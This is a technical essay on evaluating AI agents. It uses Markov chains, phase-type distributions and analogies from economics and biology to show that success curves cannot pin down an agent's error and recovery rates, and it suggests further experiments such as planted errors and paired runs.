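A different kind of recovery test has a similar symmetry. Some benchmarks restart agents from a checkpoint partway through a task, try several possible next actions, and record which action does best. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that two actions with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 produce the same distribution of winners as two with 0.2 and 0.1, however many trials there are. In both cases, with one trial per action, the better action wins alone 18% of the time,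 the worse one wins alone 8% of the time, and they tie 74% of the time. The benchmark could therefore give the same result for an agent that nearly always recovers and one that rarely does. Reporting the overall success rate as well as the winners removes the ambiguity.

### Reporting an interval

An evaluator who has only a survival curve should report that the recovery probability is between 0% and 94.5%. Fitting software will often return a single value anyway, but that value depends on where the search started or on other choices that cannot be checked against the curve. The midpoint, 47%, is no better supported than 5% or 90%. More runs would make the endpoints more precise but would not reduce the range to a single value.

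Economists call this situation partial identification. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, has the analyst report the sharp identification region, the set of all values that could have produced the observed data under the stated assumptions. The analyst starts with weak assumptions, then adds stronger ones and shows how far each shrinks the set, so readers can see which conclusions come from the data and which come from the assumptions.

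For an agent's rates, the region is a curve through the possible combinations, so three separate intervals describe it only loosely. For example, a q of 0.1 and a b of 0.3 each fall within their own intervals, but together they would make failure at step 2 twenty times as likely as observed. An evaluator should therefore publish the formulas for b and r in terms of q along with the intervals.

If the evaluator assumes that the agent errs on at most 5% of its clean steps, the recovery probability can be no higher than 89.3%. If the evaluator also assumes that the agent corrects at least half its errors, q must be at least 0.0094, and the recovery probability lies between 50% and 89.3%. The 50% lower bound comes entirely from the second assumption. Assuming r = 0 would reduce q to two possible values, 0.0046 and 0.3254, but it would also assume the recovery probability instead of inferring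 it from the data. Molinari quotes a 1950 warning from Koopmans and Reiersøl against choosing a model because it makes the quantity of interest identifiable.

Studies of transcripts can help show which assumptions are reasonable. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 agent runs, using two language models to propose labels and three researchers to check them. On desktop and browser tasks, agents recovered from 45.6% of errors with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60.9% with Kimi K2.5 and 65.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a separate set of web tasks, an agent using GPT-5 recovered from 32.8%. Errors still open at the end of a run were counted as unrecovered, so these rates may understate the chance of eventual recovery. All four rates would be compatible with the worked chain's survival curve.

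The median recovery took two steps on the desktop and browser tasks and three on the web tasks. The median is also two steps in the worked chain, but 23 for the slow-breakdown agent. An evaluator might reasonably assume that at least half of recoveries take no more than five steps. This would require r + b to be at least 0.13 and would lower the maximum error rate from 0.3254 to 0.20. It would not narrow the range for the recovery probability, because the no-recovery agent and the 94.5% agent both remain possible.

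### When errors are rare

Once the hazard has levelled off at its long-run value, h, survival is multiplied by 1 − h at each step. Putting that into the formula for successive points of the curve gives

h × (q + r + b − h) = qb.

The smaller solution is the hazard, which is 0.00461 for every agent in the table. When errors are rare compared with the rate at which they end, q and h are both small beside r + b. The bracket is then close to r + b, and

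h ≈ q × b/(r + b) = error rate × chance of not recovering.

In this approximation, a fraction q of clean runs enter the error state at each step, and a share b/(r + b) of those errors eventually become fatal. It gives 0.00462 for the low-error agent, which is almost exactly right, and 0.0050 for the error-prone agent, which is about 8% too high. For the high-error agent it gives 0.0065, which is 41% too high. For the slow-breakdown agent it gives 0.05, about eleven times too high, because in the long run 92% of that agent's surviving runs are already in the error state and few can make a new error.

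The survival curve is 1.0144 × 0.9954^N − 0.0144 × 0.6746^N. By seven steps the second term has fallen below 0.001, and the curve is almost a pure exponential. An evaluator who tests only longer tasks, or who has too few runs to measure that small term, will learn little beyond the long-run hazard. The hazard approximately determines the product of the error rate and the chance of not recovering, but not the two values separately. A half-life of the kind Ord fitted has the same limitation.

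If only the hazard is known, even the 94.5% ceiling no longer holds. An agent could err on 10% of its clean steps, correct 95% of those errors on the next step, fail on the other 5%, and still have a hazard of 0.0046. It would survive 100 steps in 63.6% of runs, compared with 63.9% for the agents in the table.

### Predicting the effect of better checking

Not knowing the error and recovery rates matters when someone wants to change one of them. *System identifiability in a time-evolving agent-based model*, a study of infections spreading through a hospital, points out that unidentified parameters are a practical problem only if their possible values lead to different predictions about something important.

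Suppose a developer plans to make the agent run tests after each edit and expects this to double the recovery rate, r. Another project would halve the error rate, q, perhaps by giving the agent better documentation. The table shows survival over 100 steps in each case.

| Agent | Unchanged | r doubled | q halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-recovery | 63.9% | 63.9% | 80.0% |
| Low-error | 63.9% | 65.9% | 79.9% |
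| Error-prone | 63.9% | 77.4% | 79.3% |
| High-error | 63.9% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| Slow-breakdown | 63.9% | 65.9% | 66.8% |

Doubling r would add 13.5 percentage points for the error-prone agent but only 2.0 for the low-error agent. The curve therefore does not show whether the tests are worth building.

The recovery probability alone would not determine the gain from doubling r either. The error-prone and slow-breakdown agents both correct 83% of their errors, but the slow-breakdown agent gains only 2.0 points. Doubling r leaves qb unchanged and adds r to q + r + b, so the gain depends on the value of r. Since r can be anywhere from 0 to 0.2525, survival after the change would be between 63.9% and 77.5%. If the error rate is at most 5% and the recovery probability is at least half, as assumed earlier, r must be at least 0.16 and survival would be between 73.9% and 77.5%. For some budgets,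 that range would be narrow enough to approve the project, even with q and the recovery probability still uncertain.

The developer can make some choices without knowing the hidden rates. In every row, halving q helps more than doubling r. The average number of steps before failure is (q + r + b)/(qb), which is 220 for all five agents. Doubling r raises it to (q + 2r + b)/(qb), and halving q raises it to (q + 2r + 2b)/(qb). Halving q therefore always adds 1/q more steps than doubling r does. If both projects cost the same and would work as planned, the developer should choose the one that halves q.

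Wang and colleagues conclude from the three-state chain that long-run survival "depends mainly" on r. They hold q at 0.03 and b at 0.05, where raising r from 0 to 0.25 adds 53 percentage points to survival over 100 steps. With the low-error agent's q and b, the same increase would add only 15 points. How much recovery matters therefore depends on q and b, and high survival alone is not evidence of good recovery.

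Epidemiologists have met the same problem. Kao and Eisenberg (2018), in *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model*, fitted a dengue model to the 2010 outbreak in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. They took two parameter sets that fitted almost equally well and simulated removing 10% of immature mosquitoes each day. The epidemic hardly shrank with one set and died out early with the other. Their model was structurally identifiable, so perfect data would in principle have distinguished the two sets, whereas even perfect survival data would not distinguish the agents in the table.

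The developer also assumes that extra checking affects only r. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a recovery step in which an agent using Qwen3-14B looks again at its surroundings in a simulated household. They ran 106 tasks to a fixed point, then continued each one twice, once with the extra look and once without. When the agent had been shown outdated information, the extra look turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. When its information was correct, the extra look turned 2 failures into successes and 6 successes into failures.

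In the three-state chain, this kind of harm could appear as a higher error rate. Doubling r would leave the error-prone agent's long-run hazard unchanged if q also rose from 0.03 to 0.055. For the low-error agent, a rise in q from 0.005 to 0.0054 would be enough. A trial that runs the agent with and without the new checks measures their net effect directly, so the developer can decide whether to keep the checks without knowing any of the three rates.

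### What the evaluator can safely report

An evaluator can report some quantities without knowing the separate rates, because they are the same for every agent that fits the curve. They include the measured success rates, the sum q + r + b, the product qb, the long-run hazard of 0.0046 and the average of 220 steps before failure. Kao and Eisenberg found that the basic reproduction number (the average number of people infected by one case in a fully susceptible population) also differed little between two sets of parameters in their dengue model, at 1.30 and 1.33. They add that this number was not enough to predict the effect of removing mosquitoes.

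Extrapolating to longer tasks is also safe if the three-state chain is right and its rates stay constant. Under those assumptions, each of the five agents would survive 200 steps in 40.3% of runs and 500 steps in 10.1%. The assumption of constant rates needs separate evidence, because Zhao found that making a task longer can make even its early steps harder.

These predictions hold only for the same agent under the same scoring rule. If a customer required clean-finish scoring, the slow-breakdown agent would succeed in 5.0% of 100-step runs and the error-prone agent in 58.0%.

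## Why different hidden chains give the same failure times

The agents compared so far have different rates, but each makes only one kind of error. A real agent can make several kinds, such as a typo that the next test run reveals and a misread instruction that goes undetected. Its success curve then doesn't determine how many kinds of error there are or how often each occurs.

Suppose a mixed-error agent has a 2.5% chance of making a minor error on each clean step and a 0.5% chance of making a serious one. It corrects a minor error with probability 0.30 per step, and minor errors are never fatal. A serious error becomes fatal with probability 0.30 per step, and the agent never corrects one. In both this agent and the worked example, 3% of clean steps lead to an error, and 30% of open errors end at each step. Of the errors that end, five-sixths are corrected and one-sixth are fatal. The two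 agents are therefore equally likely to be clean, in error or failed after any number of steps, so their curves match under survival scoring, clean-finish scoring and any scoring rule in between.

The two agents would respond differently to an improvement in recovery. Doubling the recovery rate helps the agent in the worked example a good deal. Doubling both recovery rates of the mixed-error agent slightly lowers its survival over 100 steps, from 63.9% to 62.8%. Its recovery rate from serious errors is zero, so doubling doesn't change it. The agent does return to the clean state sooner after other errors, which gives it more clean steps on which to make a serious error.

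### Phase-type distributions

In all these chains, the number of steps until failure has a phase-type distribution, which is the distribution of the time a finite Markov chain takes to reach an absorbing state. A representation of this distribution is a set of hidden states, starting probabilities and rates that produces it. The survival curve gives, for every N, the share of runs that last more than N steps, so it contains the same information as the distribution.

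In *Phase-type distributions and representations* (2003), Commault and Mocanu trace the idea of phase-type distributions to Erlang's 1917 work on telephone traffic and the general definition to Neuts in 1975. Engineers use these distributions for repair times and times to failure, and health researchers use them for hospital stays. Most of this literature covers chains that can move at any moment, but Commault and Mocanu note that the results have natural counterparts for chains that move in steps.

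Rizk, Burke and Walsh (2019), in *On the Non-uniqueness of Representations of Coxian Phase-Type Distributions*, count the parameters of a chain with n unfinished (non-absorbing) states. It has n starting probabilities, n(n − 1) rates between unfinished states and n rates into the absorbing state, for a total of n² + n. One fewer is free because the starting probabilities must add up to 1. The distribution of failure times contains only 2n − 1 independent numbers, which are the coefficients of its generating function, n in the denominator and n − 1 in the numerator. With two unfinished states, the chain has 6 parameters and the distribution has 3 independent numbers. With ten, the counts are 110 and 19.

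Agents that start clean and cannot fail without first making an error have fewer unknown rates, but still too many. Suppose an agent makes k kinds of error, and one kind never turns into another. Each kind has its own error, recovery and breakdown rates, so there are 3k rates to find. Survival scoring gives at most 2k numbers, because success after one step is certain, which removes one of the curve's 2n − 1 numbers (here n = k + 1). Clean-finish scoring gives at most 2k + 1.

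| Kinds of error | Rates to find | Numbers from survival scoring | Numbers from clean-finish scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 7 |

Clean-finish scoring therefore identifies the rates only if the agent makes a single kind of error, but it determines the overall recovery probability even with several kinds. At each clean step, the probability that the agent makes an error it will never correct is q × (1 − recovery probability), where q now covers errors of every kind. The average number of clean steps in a run is 1 divided by that product. It also equals the sum of the clean-finish success rates at every length from zero upwards, which is 200 in the worked chain. The success rate at one step gives q = 0.03, so the chance of not recovering is 1/(0.03 × 200), or one in six. This calculation requires that the grader pass no run with an open error, that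 q stay constant, and that the agent never fail directly from the clean state. The curve must also be long enough for the evaluator to estimate the whole sum.

### The matrix that links equivalent chains

For each chain, let p be the list of starting probabilities, T the table of probabilities for moves between unfinished states, and f the list of chances of failing at the next step from each state. The chance of failing at exactly step N is the matrix product p × T^(N−1) × f. Two chains have the same distribution of failure times if this product is the same for both at every N.

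Suppose chains A and B have the same number of unfinished states, and neither has more states than its distribution needs. Their failure times have the same distribution if and only if there is an invertible matrix M for which

- p_A × M = p_B
- T_B = M⁻¹ × T_A × M
- M × f_B = f_A

These conditions are enough because, when we write chain A's formula in terms of chain B, every M⁻¹ cancels with an M, which leaves chain B's formula. Proving that the conditions are also necessary takes more work. According to Rizk and colleagues, *A minimal representation of Markov arrival processes and a moments matching method* (Telek and Horváth, 2007) established the conditions on p and T. Rizk and colleagues added the condition on f.

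Let A be the error-prone agent of the worked example and B the low-error agent. With semicolons separating the rows, their tables are

T_A = [0.97, 0.03; 0.25, 0.70] and T_B = [0.995, 0.005; 0.025, 0.675]

Both start clean, so p is (1, 0) for each. The failure lists are f_A = (0, 0.05) and f_B = (0, 0.30). The matrix that links them is

M = [1, 0; 5/6, 1/6]

The first row of M is (1, 0), so the starting probabilities match. M × f_B is (0, 0.30/6), which equals f_A. The condition on T is the same as T_A × M = M × T_B, which holds because both products are [0.995, 0.005; 0.8333, 0.1167].

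The second row of M means that an error-prone run in the error state has the same future survival chances as a low-error run that is clean with probability 5/6 and in error with probability 1/6. For example, both have a 5% chance of failing at the next step.

The error-prone agent's chain cannot reproduce every distribution that the low-error agent's chain can, because the second row of M⁻¹ is (−5, 6), which cannot be a pair of probabilities. A low-error run that starts in the error state has a 30% chance of failing immediately, while no starting mixture of the error-prone agent's states gives more than 5%. In 1989 O'Cinneide introduced the term majorization for this one-sided relation, in which one chain can reproduce every distribution that another produces from any starting probabilities. He also called a chain simple if different starting probabilities always give different distributions.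 A chain with two kinds of error that share the same recovery and breakdown rates is not simple, because a run's survival does not depend on which kind of error it starts in.

The same matrix M covers lenient grading if we replace f with a list of the probabilities that a run passes when it stops in each state. For the low-error agent under clean-finish scoring, this list is (1, 0), and M maps it to (1, 5/6). The low-error agent with this strict grader therefore has the same success curve as the error-prone agent with a grader that passes five out of six runs that end in error.

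### Converting a chain to canonical form

An evaluator can use the theorem to check two given chains, but fitting data requires choosing one chain from the many that fit. The usual solution is a canonical form, a restricted type of chain that can represent a group of equivalent ones. In the Coxian form, a run goes through phases in a fixed order, and at each step it can stay in its phase, move to the next, or fail. Its table is bidiagonal, with non-zero entries only on the diagonal, for staying in a phase, and immediately to the right of it, for moving on. The form has n − 1 rates for moving on and n for failing, and the total of 2n − 1 equals the number of parameters the distribution can determine.

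Cumani proved in 1982 that any chain without loops has an equivalent Coxian form with no more states than the original and with its phases ordered from fastest to slowest. Commault and Mocanu sketch the proof as a procedure. For example, an agent that never recovers might make serious errors on 1% of clean steps and minor errors on 2%. A serious error becomes fatal with probability 0.5 per step and a minor one with probability 0.1.

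1. List the routes to failure. One-third of runs leave the clean state (probability 0.03 per step) for a serious error (0.5). Two-thirds leave it for a minor error (0.1).
2. Put the fastest phase of each route first. The total time does not depend on the order, so the routes become 0.5 then 0.03, and 0.1 then 0.03.
3. Give both routes the same first phase. A wait that ends with probability 0.1 per step is equivalent to a phase that ends with probability 0.5, after which the whole wait is over for one-fifth of runs (0.1/0.5) and the rest enter a phase that ends with probability 0.1. The chance that the wait ends is 0.1 at every step in both versions.
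4. Merge the shared phase and repeat for the next fastest.

In the resulting chain, a run leaves the first phase with probability 0.5 per step and always enters the second. It leaves the second with probability 0.1 per step, and 14% of those exits are failures while the other 86% lead to the third phase. In the third phase it fails with probability 0.03 per step. Both versions have a 0.7% chance of failing at step 2 and an average failure time of 40.7 steps.

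The ordered Coxian form makes fitting more stable. When software fits the full table, it can drift among endless combinations of rates that fit equally well, but each distribution that has an ordered Coxian form has only one without unnecessary phases. Any Coxian chain with valid probabilities also describes a real distribution. Another way to reduce the number of parameters is to describe a distribution by a minimal list of numbers, such as its moments (the averages of the failure time, its square and so on), but it is hard to tell whether a given list belongs to any real distribution (Mészáros, Telek and Papp, 2014).

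However, the phases of a canonical form need not correspond to anything the agent does. In the example, the agent stays clean for 33 steps on average, but the first Coxian phase lasts an average of two. An evaluator who labelled that phase "clean" would greatly overestimate the error rate. Two laboratories that fit the same canonical form to the same data should get the same numbers, but their agreement is not evidence that the phases match the agent's actual states.

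### Removing the recovery loop

The no-recovery agent has the worked chain's survival curve without its loop from clean to error and back. Nearly every chain with two unfinished states has an equivalent of this kind. The staying probabilities of a chain without loops are the eigenvalues of its table, so we look for the eigenvalues of the worked chain's table. They solve

x² − 1.67x + 0.6715 = 0

The solutions are real if 1.67² − 4 × 0.6715 is not negative. For any two-state table, this quantity equals the squared difference between the two staying probabilities plus 4qr, so it is never negative. Here it is 0.27² + 4 × 0.0075 = 0.1029, and the solutions are 0.9954 and 0.6746. Subtracting each from 1 gives the no-recovery agent's error and breakdown rates, 0.0046 and 0.3254.

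This always works for chains that can move at any moment. It can fail for chains that move in steps, because the smaller eigenvalue can be negative and so can't be used as a staying probability. The eigenvalue is negative only when q + r + b is greater than 1 + qb, which requires the agent to switch between clean and error at nearly every step. With q = r = 0.9 and b = 0.1, for instance, the hazard at the first four steps is 0%, 9%, 1% and 8%, and no chain without a loop can reproduce that pattern. Few real agents are likely to behave this way unless a "step" covers a large amount of work.

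With three or more unfinished states, some loops cannot be removed even from chains that can move at any moment. Commault and Mocanu give an example with three identical machines, of which one runs at a time and fails at rate 1. A lazy repairer does nothing until two machines are down, then works until both are fixed. The system fails for good when all three are down. If the repair rate is 10 or 20, all the eigenvalues are real, and a Coxian chain with the same number of states has the same failure times. If the repair rate is below about 5.7, two eigenvalues are complex, and no chain without loops can match the failure times, however many states it has. Commault and Mocanu find it paradoxical that faster repair makes the system cycle more but also makes the loop unnecessary for describing the failure times.

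O'Cinneide proved in 1991 that a chain with real eigenvalues always has an equivalent without loops, but the equivalent may need extra states. Commault and Mocanu cite a chain with three unfinished states whose smallest equivalent without loops has four. When an evaluator compares a model with recovery against one without it, the recovery model may therefore fit better only because both models have the same number of states.

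Mathematicians still have no general method for finding the smallest chain that produces a given distribution. In *A Non-convex Optimization Approach of Searching Algebraic Degree Phase-type Representations*, Liu, Yao and Zhang (2024) give an exact condition for when a chain needs only as many states as the degree of the generating function's denominator, the lowest number possible. They test the condition with an optimization algorithm and show that the same method works for chains that move in steps. In *A Note on Unicyclic Representations of Phase Type Distributions*, He and Zhang prove that for any chain with three unfinished states, a form with a single feedback loop can produce the same distribution. They also give a counterexample to the conjecture that this holds for chains of every size.

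### Two fits to the same 5,000 times

Even in Coxian form, more than one set of rates can fit the data if the order of the phases is not fixed. Rizk and colleagues simulated 5,000 failure times from a Coxian chain with three phases, using rates from a study of health care data. They then ran the fitting software from ten starting points and got two different solutions, both with a log-likelihood of −15924.19.

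| Quantity | True value | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate from phase 1 to phase 2 | 0.55 | 0.570 | 0.170 |
| Rate from phase 1 to exit | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Rate from phase 2 to phase 3 | 0.05 | 0.029 | 0.096 |
| Rate from phase 2 to exit | 0.15 | 0.143 | 0.474 |
| Rate from phase 3 to exit | 0.10 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Average time in phase 1 | 1.8 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Average time in phase 2 | 5.0 | 5.82 | 1.75 |
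| Average time in phase 3 | 10.0 | 10.98 | 10.98 |

The first solution is close to the truth, but we know this only because the data came from a simulation. With real data, we could not tell which solution was closer, because both have the same likelihood. The average times in the first two phases swap, and the rate from the second phase to the third more than triples. Renaming the hidden states can't explain this difference, because each phase would keep its rates under a new name.

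Running the software from many starting points may still miss a solution. Rizk and colleagues therefore developed a method that fits the data once and calculates every other Coxian solution from that fit. They proved that equivalent Coxian chains have the same exit rate from the first phase and the same average phase times in a different order. For each possible order, the method uses the exit rate from the first phase to calculate the rate at which runs move on to the second, then finds the remaining rates that reproduce the moments of the original distribution. If this requires a negative rate, the order is not feasible.

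In the example, four of the six possible orders fail because they put the phase that lasts 10.98 on average first or second. Almost no runs exit from the first phase, so nearly all of them complete the first two. If this phase were one of those two, it alone would take longer than the average total time of about 9.4. It has to come last, where only 17% of runs reach it, which leaves the two orders that the software found.

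In another of their examples, the three phases last about 1, 4.7 and 38.6 on average, and all six orders are feasible. More than 98% of runs go through every phase, so the total time is close to the sum of three separate waits, and their order hardly matters. A third example, with four phases, has no equivalent. Rizk and colleagues warn against rearranging the phases of a fitted model by hand, for instance from shortest to longest, because the new order may not be feasible. The number of orders to check grows quickly, to 362,880 for nine phases, but each check takes much less computation than refitting the model.

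The equivalent mistake for an agent would be to treat the first phase of a fitted chain as "time before the first error". The length of that phase differs by a factor of more than three between the two solutions, and collecting more failure times would not show which is right.

### How biologists choose between equivalent chains

Researchers have dealt with this problem since the 1980s in studying ion channels, proteins that open and close tiny pores in cell membranes. A recording from a single channel shows when it is open or closed. If some closures are brief and others long, researchers add several hidden closed states to the model, but each of these states may not correspond to a real shape of the protein.

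*Modelling ion channels with a view towards identifiability* (Siekmann, 2025) reviews what can be determined from such recordings. A classical limit on the number of rates, dating back to work by Fredkin and Rice in the mid-1980s, is twice the number of open states times the number of closed states. With one open and two closed states, the limit is four rates. A model in which every state connects to every other has six, so infinitely many combinations of rates fit the same recordings.

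A model within the limit can still have an equivalent with a different structure. Suppose an open channel enters a brief closed state at 8 per second and a long one at 2 per second, and reopens from them at 100 and 5 per second respectively. In another model, the channel has an ordinary closed state with a deep closed state behind it. It enters the ordinary state at 10 per second, then either reopens at 81 per second or enters the deep state at 17.8 per second, from which it returns to the ordinary state at 6.2 per second. Both models have four rates, and apart from rounding they produce identical recordings. The analogous question for an agent is whether it makes two separate kinds of error or one kind that can get worse.

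Kienker's *Equivalence of aggregated Markov models of ion-channel gating* (1989) examines cases in which different hidden chains produce the same observed data. *Modelling modal gating of ion channels with hierarchical Markov models* adds that even the number of hidden states does not reliably indicate the number of real conditions. A fitted model may have more closed states than the protein has closed shapes, and a real shape may affect the recording too little to appear in the model.

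Mangold, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of structures for ion channel kinetic models*, searched systematically through possible model structures, using measured currents from mouse and human heart cells. The successful models had certain features in common. Features that every successful model shares are better supported than any single model, and an evaluator could look for features shared by all the chains that fit an agent's success curve.

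Siekmann argues that recordings made under constant conditions are unlikely to reveal a channel's mechanism, and recommends collecting other kinds of data. One option is to change the concentration of a molecule that binds to the channel and record how the channel responds. Another is to analyse when the channel switches between patterns of activity, since these switches are closely linked to changes in the protein's shape. Both options use new measurements to choose between models that fit the original recordings equally well.

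In *Identifying Markov chain models from time-to-event data*, Radulescu, Grigoriev and colleagues (2023) studied the times between successive bursts of a gene's activity, and their findings apply directly to agents. They found five different arrangements of three hidden states that can produce exactly the same distribution of times. They also proved that the rates in chains of this kind can be identified only if the process starts in a state from which the event can happen directly. Under survival scoring, an agent that starts clean does not meet this condition, because it has to make an error before it can fail.

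An evaluator could meet the condition by starting runs with an error already present, for example by giving the agent a program with a bug. The share of these runs that fail at the first step is the breakdown rate, which is 5% for the error-prone agent and 30% for the low-error one. The breakdown rate and the ordinary survival curve together determine q and r. The planted errors must resemble the ones the agent makes by itself. For example, 30% of the mixed-error agent's runs would fail at the first step after a planted serious error, but none would after a minor one.

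## Whether the shape of the curve reveals recovery

An evaluator who cannot identify the three rates cannot reliably infer recovery from the curve's shape either. In METR's data the hazard declines with task length, which could mean that agents notice and repair their mistakes. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks also makes the hazard fall, even if the agent never corrects anything, and the worked chain can produce a rising, flat or falling hazard depending on the grader.

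### The declining hazard in METR's data

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter than the half-life model:

success(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard is proportional to t^(k − 1), so it is constant when k is 1, rises when k is above 1 and falls when k is below 1. The hazard at ten hours is 40% of the hazard at one hour when k = 0.6, and 23% when k = 0.37.

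Hamilton found a shape below 1 for every model. The shape was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. More capable models had a lower hazard at every task length, but their hazard did not decline more steeply. Hamilton reran the analysis after METR released new data in February, and the results changed little. Hamilton suggested that humans may be better than models at correcting errors, if the fitted curves are the right ones.

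In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis, mainly because the Weibull shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. A lower shape isn't simply better or worse. The table compares three Weibull curves with the same 50% length.

| Shape k | Success at a tenth of the 50% length | Success at ten times the 50% length |
|---|---|---|
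| 1 | 93.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 84.0% | 6.3% |
| 0.37 | 74.4% | 19.7% |

Hamilton and Ord were both cautious about the fits. The Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's logistic curve for the other seven. The two curves are close in the middle but far apart at high reliability. Ord notes that the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is twenty times shorter under the Weibull curve than under the logistic. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% length was very good and its 80% length only average, which should have given it a more human-like shape, but its fitted shape was similar to those of other agents.

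### How the grader changes the hazard

For any success curve, we can calculate the hazard at step N as 1 − success(N)/success(N − 1). Under survival scoring, this is the chance that a surviving run fails at that step. Under clean-finish scoring, it is only the proportional drop in the curve between one task length and the next, because a run that is in error at step 5 may be clean again at step 8. A Weibull fit does not distinguish between the two cases.

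The table gives the hazard of the worked chain for three values of the lenient-pass probability, g.

| Step | Survival scoring (g = 1) | g = 0.846 | Clean-finish scoring (g = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.46% | 3.00% |
| 2 | 0.15% | 0.46% | 2.23% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 0.46% | 1.68% |
| 5 | 0.36% | 0.46% | 1.03% |
| 10 | 0.45% | 0.46% | 0.54% |
| 20 | 0.46% | 0.46% | 0.46% |

All three columns describe the same agent, which corrects five of every six errors. To see why the directions differ, let x be the ratio of one success rate to the one before it. The formula that links successive points of the curve gives

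next x = 1.67 − 0.6715/x

The number 0.6715 is 1 − q − r − b + qb. Since it is positive, a larger x now means a larger x at the next step, and the ratios move steadily in one direction towards 0.9954. Under survival scoring, the first ratio is 1, so the ratios fall and the hazard rises from zero to 0.0046. Under clean-finish scoring, the first ratio is 1 − q = 0.97, so the ratios rise and the hazard falls from 0.03 to 0.0046. In general, the first hazard is q(1 − g), and the hazard falls if that is above its long-run value and rises if it is below. With g = 0.846, the first and long-run hazards are equal, and the success curve is an exact exponential.

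A Weibull curve fitted through the success rates at 10 and 100 steps has a shape of 1.14 under survival scoring and 0.63 under clean-finish scoring. The second value is close to the shapes that Hamilton found for AI agents. A Weibull curve with a shape of about 0.63 stays within three percentage points of the worked chain's clean-finish curve from 1 to 100 steps.

A falling hazard does reveal recovery in one situation, when the grader passes only runs that finish clean, the rates are constant and every task is equally difficult. If r is zero, the curve is then (1 − q)^N and the hazard is flat, so a falling hazard means that the agent corrects some of its errors. The size of the fall also gives a rough estimate of the fraction it corrects. The long-run hazard is approximately q times the chance of not recovering, so dividing it by q estimates that chance as 0.0046/0.03, or 15%, compared with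 a true value of one in six. METR's automatic tests may be close enough to clean-finish scoring for this argument, but its tasks are certainly not all equally difficult.

### A mixture of tasks that imitates recovery

The worked chain's clean-finish curve is

success(N) = 0.921 × 0.9954^N + 0.079 × 0.6746^N

This formula also describes an agent that faces two kinds of task and never corrects an error. On 92.1% of tasks, it makes an error on 0.46% of steps, and on the other 7.9%, it makes an error on 32.5% of steps. With unrounded numbers, its success curve is exactly the same as that of the worked chain, where the agent corrects 83% of its errors.

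Each task in the mixture has a constant hazard. At the first step, the average hazard is 0.921 × 0.0046 + 0.079 × 0.325, or 0.03. The agent soon fails most of the hard tasks, so they make up 1.2% of its successes at five steps and 0.2% at ten. The average hazard falls because the remaining successes come almost entirely from easy tasks.

Heckman (2023), in *Multistate Duration Models*, proves that hidden differences always bias the estimated hazard in this direction. The proof splits the slope of the pooled hazard into two parts:

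slope of the pooled hazard = average slope within tasks − variance of the hazard between tasks

Both the average and the variance cover only the tasks on which the agent is still succeeding. The variance cannot be negative, so differences between tasks can only make the pooled hazard fall faster or rise more slowly. For a chain that moves in steps, the variance must be divided by 1 minus the average hazard. In the mixture, the variance at the first step is 0.0075, which gives 0.0075/0.97 = 0.0077, the drop from 3.00% to 2.23% in the clean-finish column above. Ridder and Verbakel, in *On the estimation of the proportional hazards model*, find the same bias when analysts leave relevant variables out of a standard survival model.

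A rising pooled hazard is therefore evidence that the hazard rises within at least some tasks, but a falling one could come from tasks whose own hazards fall, stay constant or rise. Zhao shows that for Weibull curves, if difficulty multiplies each task's hazard by a fixed factor, a pooled shape of 0.6 is compatible with any within-task shape of 0.6 or more. When Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but varied widely in difficulty, the shape fitted to the pooled data was 0.53.

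METR's logistic curves have a similar limit. A mixture of constant hazards can produce the whole curve if the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is no more than a quarter of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ratio is almost exactly a quarter.

The human curve also pools people of different ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR recruited multiple engineers and typically collected about four human attempts per task. More variety in ability lowers the pooled curve's shape parameter, so a value of 0.37 is weak evidence that humans correct more of their errors.

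### True and spurious duration dependence

Economists face this problem when they study unemployment. The longer people have been out of work, the less likely they are to find a job in the next month. Being unemployed may itself reduce their chances, perhaps because employers distrust long gaps. Or each person's chances may be constant, and the people with the best chances find jobs first. Economists call the first explanation true duration dependence and the second spurious duration dependence.

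In the proportional hazard model, observed and hidden characteristics multiply a hazard shared by everyone. Lancaster and Nickell (1980) argued that changes in this shared hazard over time could not be distinguished from the effect of hidden characteristics. *True and Spurious Duration Dependence* (Elbers and Ridder, 1982) shows that they can be if the hazard also depends on observed variables. *The Identifiability of the Proportional Hazard Model* (Heckman and Singer, 1984) gives different conditions, including some for models that have no observed variables but assume a particular formula for the hazard.

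We cannot use the data to test the assumptions about hidden differences that these results rely on. A later survey by Heckman and Taber, *Econometric mixture models and more general models for unobservables in duration analysis*, explains that Elbers and Ridder need the hidden factor to have a finite average, while Heckman and Singer instead restrict how often extreme values occur. Without one of these conditions, infinitely many combinations of shared hazard and hidden differences fit the same data.

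To see how an observed variable helps, suppose an evaluator could handicap an agent so that its hazard doubled throughout every task. If all tasks were alike, the handicap would square each success rate and raise the hazard at step 3 of the clean-finish curve from 1.7% to 3.3%. In the mixture, the hazard would rise only to 1.9%, because the handicapped agent would already have failed more of the hard tasks.

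A handicap that affected every task equally would be hard to find, but an evaluator can get the same result by running each task twice and counting it as a success only if both runs pass. This squares the chance of success on every task, which is equivalent to doubling the hazard.

### Running each task twice

At 10 steps, the recovery model and the mixture both predict a success rate of 88.1%, but they give different probabilities that two runs of the same task both succeed.

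- In the recovery model, every task has the same chance of success, so two independent runs both pass with probability 0.881² = 0.78.
- In the mixture, the agent passes an easy task with probability 0.9548 and a hard one with probability 0.0195. Two runs both pass with probability 0.921 × 0.9548² + 0.079 × 0.0195² = 0.84.

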